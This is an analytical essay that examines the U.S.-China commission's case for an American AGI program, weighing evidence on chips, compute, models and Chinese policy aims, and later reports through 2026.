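The idea of a race won more support than the program did. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi showed a clip from *The Matrix* and warned that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI" (U.S. Congress, 2025). A year later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026).

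The commission moved on to other priorities. Its 2025 report urged Congress to fund a quantum technology initiative, and Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes a familiar argument for it, about what "whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)" will control. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that in August 2026 Kuiken, now vice chair, called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation.

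The AI proposals in that November's annual report were mainly defensive. They included security assessments for some uses of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a requirement that exporters of advanced chips to China certify that the sales would not use up capacity needed at home. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), which summarizes some of the report's 30 recommendations, does not mention an AGI program. Two days later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models that did call for building an American model, under the heading "Build the American Alternative". It found no American open-weight model that could compete with Chinese ones on price and performance.

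## What the commission's reports show about Chinese AI

Helberg told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. The technology chapter of the 2024 report, where one would expect to find evidence of this, has about 25 pages on AI. In those pages, the commission concluded that the United States led in most of what AI development requires, and it never discussed AGI.

### The American lead in 2024

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission judged the two countries "neck-and-neck" overall across the critical technologies it studied. China had a clear advantage in batteries and electric vehicles, and the United States had one in advanced chips. On AI, the commission judged that China was having "mixed success", so quoting "neck-and-neck" as its view of the AI race misreads the report.

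The commission was also more careful about the stakes of AI than about technology in general. It opened the chapter by saying that a lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power", but in the AI pages it said only that leadership in AI "has the potential to reshape" that balance. The McKinsey estimate it cited for the economic stakes, that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the global economy, doesn't depend on who gets to AGI first.

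The American lead was clearest in chips, although it depended on allies. Nvidia and AMD dominate the design of advanced AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of them. The commission cited an August 2024 estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. By then, the Chinese state had put more than $150 billion into semiconductors over a decade, and another fund of $47.5 billion had been announced in May 2024.

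A Huawei executive claimed that the company's Ascend 910B chip could reach 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100 in training language models. Even at that level, it would trail a chip that Nvidia had released in 2020 and already replaced with a better one. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that Huawei had reduced the number of active cores in the 910B, probably because too many chips were flawed or the factory lacked capacity. Huawei was also behind in software. Four million developers used CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, while Huawei claimed 1.8 million for its own chips and software. The commission warned against underestimating Huawei, because American critics had expected the loss of Android to ruin its phone business, but five years later its replacement operating system ran on more than 900 million devices.

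The commission thought China was unlikely to catch up at scale on high-end AI chips by itself with current technology. It added that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the chips that commercial AI needs. A shortage might therefore do little harm to Chinese military AI, but it would seriously hinder an attempt to build AGI, at least if AGI requires the very large training runs that American laboratories favor. The commission's best-supported finding, the one about chips, is thus a reason to doubt that China was about to win a race to AGI. A supporter of the AGI program could still argue that the United States should press its advantage while it has one.

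**Compute and cloud.** Chinese government departments planned to raise the country's total compute from 197 to 300 exaflops between 2023 and 2025 (an exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second). A Chinese ministry ranked China second to the United States but gave no American figure, so the ranking shows little about the size of the gap. The cloud market is a better indication, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google holding 67 percent of it worldwide and Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei about 8 percent.

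Chinese companies can rent chips that export controls bar them from buying, because the controls apply when a chip crosses a border and a cloud customer never takes delivery of one. The commission cited reports that iFlytek, a voice recognition company that Washington blacklisted in 2019, was renting access to Nvidia's A100 chips, and that Chinese state-linked entities were using restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud and other cloud services. It noted that the United States had no comprehensive authority to stop this. The commission's AGI recommendation would send federal money to cloud companies but sets no conditions on who else may rent their chips.

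**Models.** The evidence on models was softer, mostly people's impressions. More than a dozen industry insiders and engineers told *The New York Times* in February 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI. In April, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said they were at least two years behind. By June, some analysts thought the best models from Baidu and Zhipu AI were about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 by some measures. GPT-4 was then 15 months old, so the analysts' view fits the shorter estimate better.

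About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models at the time, and Baidu's chief executive complained that there were too many and they were wasting compute. This is hard to reconcile with a state concentrating its resources on one goal. Chinese regulators also required companies to test their models on at least 20,000 questions and submit at least 5,000 that the model would refuse to answer, about half of which concerned political ideology and criticism of the Party.

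Chinese technology companies see more of what each user does, online and off, than American companies do, and the state's surveillance cameras have helped China's facial recognition companies. American companies have better data and much more varied users. It is unclear how much the Chinese advantage would help with AGI, since footage from street cameras helps with recognizing faces but probably not with learning to do science.

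The figures on researchers are more worrying for the United States than anything in the commission's discussion of data. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of the top 2 percent of AI researchers working in China rose from under 3 percent to 12 percent, while the share working in the United States fell from 65 to 57 percent.

**Military uses.** The commission relied heavily on a CSET study of nearly 2,000 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020. Of these, 119 appeared to be directly about AI. Autonomous vehicles made up 38 percent of the AI contracts, intelligence and surveillance systems 17 percent, and command and control 4 percent. The American military was buying AI for similar purposes. The commission warned that the sample was unclassified and predated ChatGPT. It also described a Chinese unmanned helicopter that identifies targets automatically, and a Chinese influence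 campaign that used AI-generated content across 175 websites. This is good evidence that China puts AI to military use as it becomes available. But these systems are fairly narrow, and a military could want them all without any interest in AGI.

### Whether China was pursuing AGI

The 2024 report's closest evidence of a race comes from 2017. That May, Google's AlphaGo program beat China's top player at the board game Go, a win that Chinese commentators called a "Sputnik moment". Two months later, China's State Council issued a plan to make the country a leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. The episode shows that Beijing can respond to a technological shock with money and state direction, but the plan was for AI in general rather than AGI specifically. In 2024, Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI+" initiative to use digital technology throughout the economy.

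The February 2024 hearing does not fill the gap. The commission cited Ngor Luong, then at CSET, for the finding that Chinese research spending grew 10 percent in 2022, ahead of a 7 percent target. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND testified that generative AI could make Chinese influence operations cheaper, more convincing and harder to detect. Neither point is about AGI, and the commission's discussion of AI did not cite any witness in favor of a crash program. If anything, Luong's work weakens the case for such a program, because she and two colleagues had found that most of China's government guidance funds, which mix state and private capital to steer investment into industries such as AI, "fail to live up to their ambitions".

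The journalist Garrison Lovely made a similar criticism the day the commission released the report. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he called the evidence "threadbare". He objected that the report mentioned AGI only in its recommendations, defined it inconsistently as either equaling or surpassing humans, and contained technical errors such as a reference to "ChatGPT-3".

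AGI does not appear in the chapter's key findings or its discussion of AI. The commission's definition of AGI sets two different standards, so two officials could disagree about whether the program had finished. The commission also refers to "ChatGPT-3", which OpenAI never released. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and GPT-3 was an older model. Elsewhere the commission called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model" and incorrectly wrote that generative models "transmit algorithms into text". It counted 81 data center zones abroad for the three big Chinese cloud companies, but its own figures for them add up to 83.

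Such errors don't seem to settle the strategic question. Misnaming a product doesn't change what Beijing wants, and the figures on chips and cloud computing mostly come from outside specialists. But the errors suggest that nobody who knew the technology well read these pages closely before publication, even though the commission was asking Congress to fund a very ambitious program in that technology.

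The commissioners had also received classified briefings, so they may have known things they could not print. They could still have written that they judged China to be pursuing AGI, without giving their sources, but they did not.

Another reply is that the 2017 plan is weak evidence of China's present aims because it came out five years before ChatGPT, so a critic can't use it to show that China had no interest in AGI in 2024. This is a fair point, but it also means the commission can't rely on the plan, which was its best evidence that China was racing.

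### DeepSeek and open models

In January 2025, two months after the report came out, DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones despite the export controls. The United States was still ahead, but by less than the commission's sources had thought.

Luong had joined the commission's staff by the time her paper *Two Loops* was published in March 2026. In it, she found that the best American models were still a step ahead but that the gap had "narrowed dramatically in 2025". In January 2026, Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one composite index, at about a quarter of the price. Chinese developers had narrowed the gap with much less compute. By Luong's figures, the American company xAI used about 33 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max.

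She attributed much of China's strength to two feedback loops. In the first, a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model, other developers adapt it, and the company and its rivals can build on what those developers learn. Developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by the end of 2025. In the second loop, a manufacturer adapts a small model to a task such as inspecting parts, the production line generates data that nobody could collect from the internet, and engineers use the data to improve the model. This loop needs few advanced chips, so American export controls have little effect on it. Luong thought the two loops together could give China a durable advantage even if its best models stayed behind.

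The evidence for the factory loop is thinner than the evidence for the developer loop. Luong's main example is a plant in Guangdong where cameras and AI reduced equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved about $140,000 a year, a useful gain but too small to shift the balance of power. She also quoted Tang Jie, a cofounder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, who called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". The loop is plausible, but she did not measure its effect on the models. Luong also argued that ever-larger models were bringing diminishing returns. Frontier AI has advanced a great deal since March, which makes it harder to treat the most capable models as secondary.

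In a glossary, Luong repeated the commission's 2024 definition of AGI next to a Chinese term that she translated as "general AI" but that translators often render as "artificial general intelligence". She explained that in Chinese documents the term refers to broadly capable AI and does not equate such systems with human intelligence. The official emphasis is on goals such as manufacturing productivity. An American who reads in translation that Beijing wants "AGI" could easily mistake a plan to improve manufacturing for a plan to surpass human intelligence.

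Luong concluded that China had a different theory of how a country wins at AI, through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" instead of a single breakthrough model. If so, the program the commission proposed in 2024 would have raced toward a goal that the Chinese government was not pursuing. Luong left open whether China prefers this approach or has adapted to a lack of chips. If it has adapted, its aims could change once it has more chips.

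### The 2025 and 2026 reports

The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reports that the commission's top recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body to bring together the tools of economic statecraft, not the AGI program. Judging by published summaries, the 2026 list also seems to have been about other matters, and there is no sign that the commission repeated the AGI recommendation in either year. This is only weak evidence that commissioners had changed their minds, because the commission picks new subjects each year and its earlier recommendations do not lapse.

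The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave AI more space in its 2026 report, with one chapter on China's use of data and another on the AI "stack", the layers of chips, software and models that an AI system depends on. Its findings on chips were close to those of 2024. Stan (2026), in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, quotes the commission as calling the gap in compute "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips". Chinese companies were still behind in high-end chipmaking, memory, chipmaking tools and software.

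The commission found that Chinese companies were also still renting remote access to Nvidia chips through data centers in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued rules to close that loophole only in the week the report came out, although the commission had described the problem two years earlier. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that Reuters had found more than $3 billion in Chinese computing projects using restricted Nvidia chips. If export controls account for most of the American lead in compute, as the commission believes, enforcing them may matter more to that lead than a new program would.

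In 2024 the commission was concerned that American open models were helping Chinese companies catch up, but by 2026 it was concerned about Chinese open-weight models inside the United States. According to Radio Free Asia, the commission proposed independent security assessments, with time-limited permits, covering critical infrastructure, national security and sensitive personal data. Companies would also have to disclose more about where a model came from. The commission proposed a check on chip exports to China that would cover capacity for advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and packaging. It also wanted to ban data brokers from passing sensitive personal data to anyone under Chinese jurisdiction, even with the consumer's consent.

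### How far behind China is, and what it wants

In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The commission reported a much larger gap of one or two years in 2024, although different methods may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI's estimate also can't account for unreleased models, so the real gap could be larger.

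Chinese developers may owe some of their speed to copying. In a November 2026 joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partners found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Developers can extract capabilities by training a new model on the answers of a better one. A company that depends on this method can follow closely but will have trouble taking the lead. Luong gives Chinese laboratories more credit, arguing that they now help develop the techniques that the whole field uses. Both accounts are probably true of some companies.

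Chinese AI companies and the Chinese state have different aims. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's destination was AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was its primary goal. Helberg's remark is therefore defensible if he meant Chinese companies, but much harder to defend as a description of government policy. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told the House select committee on China that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI and wanted to use AI as a general-purpose technology. This contradicts Representative Krishnamoorthi's warning to the U.S. Congress a year earlier and fits Luong's reading of Chinese policy. The distinction between company and state is only partly reassuring, because the Party could take control of AGI built by a private company.

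Spending estimates are consistent with Chan's testimony. Luong cites estimates that China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion in 2025, while four American companies invested at least $350 billion, and analysts expected Chinese spending to stay flat in 2026. Another estimate put China's 2025 spending at $98 billion, still far below the American total. A government in an all-out race would presumably want to spend more, but China may not have been able to buy the chips.
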